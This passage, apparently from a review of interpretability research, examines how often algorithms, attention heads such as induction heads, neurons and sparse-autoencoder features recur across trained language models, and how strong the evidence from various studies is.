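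Researchers can also miss an algorithm that recurs on a different task if they look for it in unsuitable coordinates. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if we write each number as a power. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run through 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 4 by 3, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, which gives 5, or 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2 to the power of 1, or 2. A search for the addition algorithm in the original coordinates could miss a version that operates on these exponents. An earlier study of transformers trained on multiplication looked for the frequencies known from addition and found no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead examines a trained transformer in coordinates suited to multiplication.

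### Whether the clock exists at all

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the two architectures don't learn different circuits. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and grouped the hidden neurons by frequency. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the neurons' inputs within the groups they examined. The inputs formed the disc that results from adding two points on a circle, which is what the pizza algorithm does. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, which had been considered a sign of the pizza algorithm.

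They also proved that the clock's version of this step cannot occur if each neuron's input is the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, and the positions of the two waves follow the same distribution. They report that trained networks almost always meet these conditions, and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

The two teams disagree about what the same network's hidden neurons receive, and they also use different standards of sameness. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by the dependence of the logits on *a* − *b*, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the shapes formed inside the hidden layer. Finding the same shape in both networks does not remove the difference between their distance-irrelevance scores of 0.17 and 0.85, but it suggests that the difference arises later in the network than Zhong and colleagues thought, or that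 it is one of degree.

The newer account also allows some variation. In a simpler network that receives the two numbers separately instead of adding their embeddings, the neurons' inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions instead of the disc's two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as one class because a suitable projection of the torus gives the disc. A researcher with a stricter standard could count them as two mechanisms. The question is not settled, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* still describes the clock and the pizza as different algorithms for the same task.

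### How much recurrence decided

If all 56 of 56 networks were found to use the matrix algorithm, Laplace's rule of succession would give a probability of 57/58, or about 0.98, that another network of the same kind uses it too. This figure assumes that the tests would have given a different result in networks that used cosets. Most of the tests would have given the same result, because the two accounts imply the same ranking of answers and, in the standard representation, a linear map can recover the same matrices under either account. Running the same tests on more networks would not have distinguished the two accounts.

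Judging by recurrence alone could have favoured the less complete explanations. The descriptions "each neuron uses one representation" and "each neuron is nearly constant on cosets" were true of all 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, while the ρ-set explanation was true of only 55. The ρ-set explanation recurs less often because it is more specific about how the neurons work together. This is a reason to use recurrence only as a tie-breaker, as the criterion requires.

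Testing a single network can greatly change the probability that the ρ-set explanation fits it. A network chosen at random from the 100 has a 55 per cent chance of fitting. All 45 networks with a guarantee of at least 95 per cent fitted, so a guarantee that high raises the probability to nearly 100 per cent. Only 10 of the other 55 fitted, so a lower guarantee reduces it to about 18 per cent. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues likewise made their strongest case against the clock by re-examining the network in which Zhong and colleagues had reported it.

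Comparing many networks was still useful, mostly because they differed. The 50 networks trained on S5 showed that networks learn some representations much more often than others, which the ρ-set explanation then accounted for by the number of neurons each representation needs. The guarantees for 100 networks showed how widely that explanation applies, which a study of one network could not have shown. Repeated runs can also expose accidents of training. Ootani's first runs seemed to show that changing the number of processor threads determines whether a network learns to generalise. Runs with more seeds showed that changing the number of threads can alter the result of an individual run, but it had no detectable effect on the share of runs that succeed.

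## Induction heads and other attention circuits in language models

Researchers listed every input to networks trained on group operations. They can't do this for a language model, so they look for circuits that do one recognisable job. The circuits they understand best consist mostly of attention heads. The simplest is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

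### How an induction circuit works

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a vector for each position, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head calculates three smaller vectors from the residual stream: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The share of attention that it directs from position *i* to position *j* is

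*A*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₘ* / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query and the sum runs over all positions up to *i*. The head averages the values using these shares as weights, and a linear map of the result goes into the residual stream at position *i*. The queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, and the values determine what the head copies.

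Suppose a model has read "violet lamp river violet". An induction circuit predicts that "lamp" comes next, using two heads in different layers:

1. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The residual stream at "lamp" now records that the previous token was "violet", and at "river" that it was "lamp".
2. At the second "violet", the later head's query matches any key that records "violet" as the previous token. Only the key at "lamp" does, so the head attends to "lamp" and raises its logit.

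Researchers call the later head an induction head and the earlier one a previous-token head. Previous-token heads form at similar times in Pythia models trained from different seeds. The circuit needs two layers because the later head uses the output of the earlier one. It works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), GPT-2 seems to have a second way to get the same result. At the second "violet", an earlier head attends to the first "violet" and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one to this and attends to position 2, which holds "lamp". Both versions produce the same attention pattern in the induction head through different steps.

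Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token recurs, the head must attend to the token that followed it earlier and make the model more likely to predict that token next. Both versions meet this definition, so two models can both have induction heads without sharing a circuit.

### Evidence from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Six formed a series ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Most of the others were small models with one to six layers, some of which had no MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons that usually accompany attention layers).

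The team measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In every standard model with more than one layer, this gap rose abruptly early in training, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (units of natural log probability) to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't have an ordinary induction circuit, didn't develop the heads and showed little in-context learning.

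Induction heads and the abrupt improvement in in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. At this stage a model may learn to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other useful circuits. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to mix each token's key with the key of the token before it, so that a single head could do what normally takes two heads in different layers. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement too, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

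They also ablated individual heads. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The ablations were harder to interpret in small models with MLP layers, because in-context learning could also come from interactions between the two kinds of layer. The team had no ablations for the large models, and only about 15 snapshots of each during training. They rated their evidence as follows:

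| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models included a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied repeated random tokens and also helped with translation. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one. Such examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on these heads.

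The study provides good evidence that induction heads recur across model sizes, but very little evidence about whether they recur across seeds. Each model had only one training run, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

### How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For instance, a model might see ten words with their opposites and then have to give the opposite of an eleventh. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two explanations of this ability in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

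The alternative to induction heads was a group called function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The sum of these outputs is a vector that can make a model perform the task without any useful examples. To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

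The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. But the two scores were correlated. Function vector heads were usually at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating induction heads could therefore reduce accuracy because some of them also carried information about the task.

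To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, then ablated function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

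Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the teams measuring different things. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in most of the larger models, although this difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads can therefore be important for predicting long texts but not for learning a task from ten examples.

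The length of training may also have mattered. In Pythia, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and function vector heads at around step 16,000, or 34 billion. The small models for which Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence were trained on only about 10 billion tokens. If function vector heads need as much training in other models as in Pythia, training ended too early for those small models to develop them. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their case was stronger for the period of abrupt change than for the end of training.

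Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more effective function vector mechanism. This does not explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, they conjecture that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, but then those with low induction scores should matter less than they do.

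This dispute shows a limitation of the recurrence criterion. Counting how many of the 12 models contained each kind of head would not have settled it, because each kind was defined as the top-scoring 2 per cent of a model's heads, which every model has. An ablation that separated the correlated heads did distinguish the explanations. Induction heads recur across model sizes, but their contribution to learning from examples changes, so using the smallest model as a reference for the largest would also have exaggerated their role.

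### Stable plans and changing heads

Tigges and colleagues tracked how Pythia models performed on four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Models of different sizes tended to learn each task after a similar amount of training, except for the smallest model, which struggled with some tasks.

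The heads that each task requires also formed at similar points in training across models. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, roughly as Olsson and colleagues found, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. The models all learned from the same data, which could explain much of the similarity in timing.

Individual heads were less constant, even within one training run. The 160-million-parameter model had a head in layer 5 that raised the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Towards the end of training this behaviour faded and a head in layer 11 began to do the same, but the model's performance hardly changed.

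The team also checked whether the algorithm changed. The path-patching scores for indirect object identification stayed level across checkpoints while individual heads joined and left the circuit. The scores would have fallen if heads of an unknown type had taken over, but not if one name-mover head had replaced another. An explanation that names particular heads may therefore fail to recur in the same network after a few billion more tokens of training, even though its account of the algorithm remains correct.

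Circuits in larger models changed less between checkpoints. They also had more components, and circuit size correlated with model size at 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Larger models seem to spread the same role over more heads, so we also can't infer the number of heads in a role from a smaller reference network.

Copy-suppression heads behave the same way in GPT-2 small and Pythia, but they hinder the first model and help the second. In GPT-2 small, they suppress the correct name. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates when the information reaches these heads, and the heads mainly suppress the more frequent one, which is incorrect. This difference fits the low Congruity scores between the two families, but it may be compatible with the shared cores that Schiffman found in GPT-2 and three other families.

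### Matching heads across 1,210 networks

The studies above started with heads whose behaviour was already familiar. To measure how often heads recur in general, Bali and colleagues compared every head in a network with heads in other networks trained from different seeds. They used 1,210 networks in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations, with 50 runs each, covered every combination of two, four or eight layers, eight or 16 heads per layer, the presence or absence of MLP layers, and two optimisers. The other two, with five runs each, were GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) trained with each optimiser.

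They compared attention patterns because these refer to the same tokens in every network, so the networks' internal coordinates don't have to be aligned. They chose one network as the anchor and gave each of its heads a stability score in four steps:

1. For one prompt, treat the head's table of attention shares as a long vector. Do the same for a head in the same layer of another network, and calculate the cosine similarity between the two vectors. It is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if the heads never attend to the same token from the same position.
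2. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other network, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these highest values over all the other networks.

As a formula, the score of head *h* is

*S*(*h*) = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σₙ maxₖ *s*(*h*, *k*)

where *N* is the number of networks, the sum runs over the networks other than the anchor, and *s*(*h*, *k*) is the average similarity to head *k* in network *n*.

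In the eight-layer model mentioned earlier, which had eight heads per layer, the average score fell from 1.0 to about 0.70 in the fifth layer, then rose again. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network.

Even unrelated heads can score well above zero, because a head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. If one head always attends to the first token and another spreads its attention evenly, their cosine similarity on a prompt of *n* tokens is √((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)/*n*), which is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens, and this effect may explain some of that decline. The effect can't explain the dip in the middle layers,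 because all the layers processed the same prompts.

The dip may partly reflect how varied the heads in a layer are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resembled others in their own layer more closely than middle-layer heads did. If all eight candidates are similar, the best one will nearly always be a good match. Several heads in the anchor can also match the same head in another network, since the method does not pair heads one to one. A useful control would compare each head's best match in other networks with its best match among the other heads in its own layer. If both were equally close, the match across networks would not identify a specific shared mechanism.

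Training length may also matter. The models with up to eight layers learned from a dataset of 2 billion tokens, while the small models of Olsson and colleagues developed induction heads after around 1 to 3 billion tokens. Some heads may therefore have been early in their development. But GPT-2 small, trained on 9 billion tokens, also had its least stable layer around the middle, so short training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

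### Unstable heads and weight decay

Bali and colleagues used ablations to find that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. They set the output of each head in the anchor to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They then correlated this rise with the heads' stability within each layer.

The evidence for this pattern is weak. The team describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each came from a single layer of the anchor network. A layer has only eight heads, so a correlation has to be above about 0.71 or below about -0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

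The choice of optimiser had a clearer effect. One set of networks used Adam and the other AdamW, which keeps weights small through weight decay. AdamW made heads noticeably more stable in all the attention-only models and in the eight- and 12-layer models with MLPs. The gains were small in shallow models with MLPs. Performance was almost the same with either optimiser.

The team suspected that large weights were part of the cause. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations ranging from −0.03 to −0.96 across all 18 configurations with at least four layers. (With only two layers, the correlation is always 1 or −1, so it is uninformative.) Larger queries can concentrate attention on fewer tokens, so small differences between networks might produce larger differences in attention. The correlations can't establish this, because AdamW may also change other aspects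 of training.

The share of networks with a given head therefore depends partly on weight decay, a training setting that barely affects performance. If the reference networks were trained with weight decay, a head could look more typical than it is among networks trained without it. If a developer hasn't published the optimiser settings, a researcher can't tell from the model's accuracy which group would be the better reference.

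With either optimiser, the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This would make sense if different sets of heads supply similar information, as happened when heads replaced one another during Pythia's training. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and the two scales are not directly comparable. A single strong direction that both networks share can also make CKA high, as in the earlier XOR example. The result is therefore better evidence that the networks carry some of the same information than that they process it the same way.

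### Comparing numbers in different model families

When a model has no copies trained from other seeds, researchers can compare it with models from other families instead. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) does this for the simple task of comparing two numbers, in models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen models had a highly consistent circuit, in which a small set of attention heads wrote the relevant information into the residual stream. In other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

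Despite these differences, the families could be using the same algorithm, since a network could carry out the same comparison with a few heads or with many. The differences still matter for interventions, because disabling a few heads might stop a Qwen model from comparing numbers but have little effect on a model from another family.

Differences between model families also affect how we should count the evidence. Suppose a researcher examines five Qwen models and one model from each of two other families, and only the Qwen models have the localised circuit. If we treat all seven models as independent, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/9, or 0.67, that the next model will have it. If the next model comes from a fourth family, it is more reasonable to count families. One family out of three has the circuit, so the probability is 2/5, or 0.40. If the next model is another Qwen model,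 the five earlier ones are the relevant cases, and the probability is 6/7, or 0.86.

### Whether induction heads are typical

Attention circuits recur in more networks when they are described more broadly. Heads that continue repeated sequences appear in nearly every multi-layer language model that researchers have checked for them. Several sizes of Pythia share an algorithm for choosing the right name, and GPT-2 small shares it in outline. At a more specific level, the number comparison circuit was consistent only within one model family, and which heads act as name movers can change during a single training run.

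Induction heads probably recur more widely than most circuits. Almost any text repeats names and phrases, so nearly every language model benefits from a way to continue them, whereas comparing numbers is useful much less often. The induction circuit is also very simple. Olsson and colleagues suggest that it is the minimal mechanism that greatly improves in-context learning, so it has less room to vary than a circuit for a task with many steps.

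The way researchers search for heads also makes recurrence look more common than it may be. They can find induction heads automatically by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens twice and checking where its heads attend. No such test exists for heads whose function nobody has described, so these heads rarely appear in surveys of what models share. Many of the middle-layer heads that Bali and colleagues found hard to match may be of this kind. Researchers who use induction heads to estimate how often an unfamiliar circuit recurs will probably overestimate it.

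Bali and colleagues have released their networks' weights, so researchers could test this by calculating each head's induction score and comparing the stability of induction heads with that of other heads at the same depth. GPT-2 small would be the best place to start because it was trained the longest, although five runs per optimiser would give only a rough estimate.

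## How many neurons and features recur across language models

Surveys of known attention heads miss any that nobody has described. A census avoids this by searching other models for a counterpart to every neuron or feature in one model. Published estimates of the share that recur range from about 1 per cent to 98 per cent, and much of this variation comes from differences in the units, measures and baselines used.

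### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared the MLP neurons of GPT-2 models trained from five seeds, at two sizes. For each neuron in one model, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in each of the four other models over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest correlation for each model.

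The highest of nearly 100,000 correlations will be above zero even if no neuron has a real counterpart. To measure this effect, the team mixed the neurons of each layer using a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation, and searched again. The mixed layer holds the same information, but its units are arbitrary combinations of neurons. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is

*E*(*i*) = (1/4) × Σₘ [ maxⱼ *ρ*(*i*, *j*) − maxⱼ *ρ*′(*i*, *j*) ]

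where the sum runs over the other models, *ρ*(*i*, *j*) is the correlation with neuron *j*, and *ρ*′(*i*, *j*) is the correlation with mixed unit *j*. The team called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, while acknowledging that no threshold is principled.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The figure was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small, a difference that surprised the team. They had kept the architecture and data the same to give the models the best chance of matching, so differences in either would probably lower these figures. For neurons that passed, the best match in the most similar model was on average only about 0.1 higher than in the least similar one, so a neuron with a close counterpart in one model usually had one in all of them.

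Most universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some fire on a particular letter, some on the token after a comma, and others in medical writing. The team also searched the weights for neurons with an unusual effect on later parts of the model. Many neurons in late layers raise the probability of a set of related tokens, and others, typically in still later layers, lower it. One suppresses years by making whole numbers between 1700 and 2050 less likely. A few neurons change how spread out the model's predictions are. Others control how strongly an attention head attends to the first token, which can effectively switch the head off.

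Universal neurons also tend to stay universal as training continues. According to *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), over 80 per cent of them persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000 in five seeds of GPT-2 small. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that persistence was lowest in layers 2 to 5, roughly where attention heads are also hardest to match. Neurons chosen by other criteria can be far less persistent. *Representational drift in a code model* cites a study of OLMo-7B that ranked neurons by their contribution to 906 facts and found that the top 1 per cent overlapped by at most 10.2 per cent between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart.

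### Why neuron counts are low

Like InceptionV1, language models have neurons that respond to several unrelated properties, and two models can combine the same properties differently. Suppose a neuron in one model adds signals for French text and digits, and a neuron in another adds signals for French text and exclamation marks. If the three signals are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the neurons is 1/2. It falls to 1/5 if each neuron adds five signals and only one is shared. Neither pair would pass the threshold of 0.5 once the baseline is subtracted, although both models represent French text.

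The distribution of the neurons' activity fits this explanation. Universal neurons are usually quiet and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one rare property. The activity of other neurons roughly follows a bell curve, as a sum of many independent signals would. The low count is therefore good evidence that neurons rarely recur, but poor evidence about how often features do.

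### Matching the arrangement of features

Researchers can try to undo this mixing with sparse autoencoders. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used them to test whether two models arrange their features in a similar way, even if the features point in different directions. They compared models of different sizes or versions in four steps:

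1. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose five most activating tokens have no keyword in common, and cases where several features match the same one.
3. Compare the directions of the remaining pairs, using the average of the leading canonical correlations and a second measure based on the distances between features.
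4. Repeat the comparison with randomly paired features.

The average canonical correlation between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A distance-based measure gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer showed no significant similarity to any other.

The method pairs features by their activations but compares their directions, so it does not guarantee a high score. Some sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 had a canonical correlation of only 0.03. But the score describes only the pairs left after the second step, typically about 20 per cent of the original ones. Discarding the punctuation pairs also raised the scores considerably. The team found that a selected fifth of the features has a similar arrangement in both models, and they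 do not conclude that 70 per cent of features recur.

They also compared features grouped by topic. Between a layer of Pythia-70M and one of Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled, and 228 features for time scored 0.59, against 0.05. Because the chance level is higher for the smaller group, comparing the two raw scores is misleading. In the two Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters, features for countries scored 0.39, against 0.17 when shuffled, a difference that was not statistically significant.

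### Features in a transformer and in Mamba

Mamba is an architecture for language models that replaces attention with a running state, which the model updates at every token. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of 130 million parameters trained on the same dataset. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of each model. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

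Each Pythia feature's best match in Mamba had a correlation of 0.68 on average. Replacing Mamba's dictionary with a random one of the same size and sparsity gave an average of about 0.2. More than 55 per cent of Pythia's features had a match above 0.7, and more than 25 per cent had one above 0.95. Neurons matched much less closely, with an average of 0.29 and fewer than 15 per cent above 0.4. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and a feature in Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to match one around Mamba's layer 8.

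A correlation of 0.7 is about 0.5 above the random baseline, so over half the features would pass roughly the same threshold that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons passed in the neuron census. The features recur more often despite the change of architecture, which supports the view that the neuron is often the wrong unit.

However, some of the high correlations may be easy to achieve. A feature that fires only on the phrase "more or less" had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation of 0.83, but any two models that can recognise the phrase could have such features. Wang and colleagues also inspected pairs by hand and noticed that a higher correlation did not always mean a closer match in meaning, because simple features match more easily than complex ones. A random dictionary does not control for this. A dictionary trained on an untrained model would be a stricter baseline, since even an untrained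 model's residual stream records which token it is processing.

Similar features can also belong to somewhat different circuits. The team found that Mamba has an induction circuit much like a transformer's, but Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position later. Matching features alone would not have revealed this difference.

### Network seeds and dictionary seeds

Autoencoders also start from random weights. When two models have different dictionaries, the models may differ, or the autoencoders may have divided up the same information differently. A researcher can change two seeds independently:

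- Changing the network seed means retraining the language model. Researchers then have to train a new dictionary on it, so the dictionary usually changes too.
- Changing the dictionary seed means retraining only the autoencoder, on activations from the same language model. Any difference in the features is then due to the autoencoder.

The second kind of variation can be very large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, and the two autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their features. If autoencoders trained on two separately trained copies of Llama also shared 30 per cent of their features, that would not be evidence that the copies differ.

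Wang and colleagues measured variation between autoencoders and variation between models on the same scale. The average best correlation was 0.81 when they changed only the autoencoder's seed, 0.73 when they compared Pythia with a copy trained from another seed, and 0.68 when they compared it with Mamba. A perfect match would score 1, so the comparison with Mamba fell short by 0.32, and about 0.19 of that was already present between two autoencoders for the same model. Changing the architecture lowered the correlation less than changing the network seed did. Correlations do not strictly add up like this, but the comparison suggests that most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba came from the autoencoders.

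Recurrence counts can be too low because a dictionary may miss features that its network represents. Suppose all ten reference networks represent a feature, but each dictionary has only a 30 per cent chance of including it. With one dictionary per network, a researcher would expect to find the feature in three networks. Laplace's rule would then give a probability of 4/12, or 0.33, that the target network has it, although every reference network does. With ten dictionaries per network, the chance of finding the feature at least once in a given network would rise to 97 per cent. The chance of a false match would also rise, so the researcher would have to give the baseline the same number of attempts.

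### Rotated coordinates

Even identical features may point in different directions in two networks. If we rotate every vector in a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weight matrices that read from it and write to it, the model's outputs stay the same, apart from some complications with normalisation. MLP activations cannot be freely rotated in this way, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

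In the single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained autoencoders on nine seeds of Pythia-70M and on small transformers that check whether brackets match. In both cases, at least 98 per cent of features at intermediate points had a counterpart in another seed with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The average similarity in Pythia was 0.91 to 0.93.

McCann then applied the autoencoder from one seed to the activations of another and measured the explained variance,

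EV = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. In Pythia, it ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative from the third layer onwards. The dictionaries seemed to match almost perfectly, but one could not reconstruct the activations that the other described.

The failure largely disappeared after McCann rotated the second network's activations to align them with the first network's. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be tables of the first and second networks' activations, respectively, on the same tokens. McCann used orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation *R* (possibly including a reflection) that makes *A*₂*R* as close as possible to *A*₁. On the rotated activations, the first network's autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99.

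### What the 98 per cent measures

The two parts of this result are difficult to reconcile. McCann argues that *R* is indistinguishable from a random rotation. In Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, a direction and its randomly rotated copy typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Even the best match among 4,096 random directions, the number in McCann's Pythia dictionaries, would usually have a similarity below 0.2. If the networks' features differed by a random rotation, independently trained dictionaries should hardly match before the rotation is applied, yet their average similarity without it was above 0.9.

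The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, in which case directions that moved little during training would match regardless of what the networks had learned. McCann does not state which seeds the autoencoders used and gives no chance baseline for the cosine similarity. Comparing dictionaries trained from different starting weights would show whether the shared start caused the matches.

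The results for dictionary seeds add to the suspicion, because a 98 per cent match between different networks is far above the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found within one. The comparison is not exact, since McCann's threshold is lenient and the autoencoders were of a type that Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable. It is still surprising that so few features went unmatched when the network changed as well. McCann's criticism of raw cosine similarity also does not apply to Lan and colleagues, whom the preprint lists among those who rely on it, because they paired features by activation and used measures that rotation does not affect.

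The recovery after rotation is also weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the bracket task, McCann's autoencoder reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for the rotated activations of other networks. A rotation could therefore achieve most of the recovery just by aligning the directions in which activations vary most, even if the networks had different features.

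The features' activity is a better test. McCann ran the first network's autoencoder on both networks and correlated each feature's activations across tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. After the rotation, 15 to 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. This suggests either that many features are shared up to a rotation and many are not, or that a rotation is too simple a map between the networks.

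In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the work for the forum LessWrong, McCann asks for particular scrutiny of the claim that the rotation is random. Part of the evidence is its distance from the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place. For *d* dimensions,

‖*R* − *I*‖² = 2*d* − 2 × trace(*R*)

The measured distance in Pythia averaged 31.99, and a random rotation should give about √1,024, or 32. But any rotation with a trace near zero gives about the same distance, including one that only moves every coordinate to a new place. McCann also checked that *R* was not close to such a reordering and that its eigenvalues were spread around the unit circle, as expected for a random rotation. These checks make a simple structure unlikely, but they do not show that every rotation is equally probable.

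Other work supports the more modest claim that networks use different coordinates for similar information. The cores of Schiffman's transformers were almost at right angles to each other, but a linear map could align them. Wang and colleagues used correlations that do not depend on coordinates and found many shared features between two Pythia models trained from different seeds. Neither result shows that the map between networks has to be a rotation.

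McCann proposes that the account would be refuted if the rotation failed to improve reconstruction in a pair of models with over 10 billion parameters. This test is lenient because the fitting procedure can leave the activations unchanged, so the fitted rotation will nearly always help. A steering test would be more demanding. McCann built vectors that change one Pythia model's behaviour and added them to models trained with other seeds, where they disturbed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original. If the account is right, rotating the vectors first should restore their intended effect, but McCann lists this as a prediction and does not report testing it.

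### Subspaces that recur when features do not

When a feature doesn't reappear in another dictionary, that dictionary may still contain the same information in a different form. For example, one person can describe positions on a map using north and east, while another uses north-east and north-west. None of their directions match, but both pairs span the same plane. Dictionaries may differ in the same way if several features lie in a small shared subspace.

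In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often features recur by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of a single GPT-2 model, changing only the dictionary seed. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 per cent, but few features were close to it. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the dictionaries, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent of them. Training more dictionaries would therefore help less than it did in the example with ten networks, where every dictionary had the same chance of finding the feature.

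The unstable features were used less often than the stable ones, and removing them raised the model's prediction error only slightly, even when the team removed four times as many of them to compensate. They were more likely to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. About 8 per cent of features were still unstable after much longer training, on 10 billion tokens.

Together, however, the unstable features occupied similar subspaces in every dictionary. The main directions of the unstable features in one dictionary captured nearly as much of the variation among a second dictionary's unstable features as the second dictionary's own main directions did. This comparison matters because the subspaces were large. Their effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the whole space, so even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the variation.

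To show how this can happen, the team generated artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. This shows that shared subspaces can cause instability but, as the team acknowledge, it doesn't show that they cause all of it in real models.

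In a control using a GPT-2 model with random weights, stable features almost disappeared over a wide range of matching thresholds, although automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well. Reappearance therefore distinguished a trained model from an untrained one better than explanation scores did.

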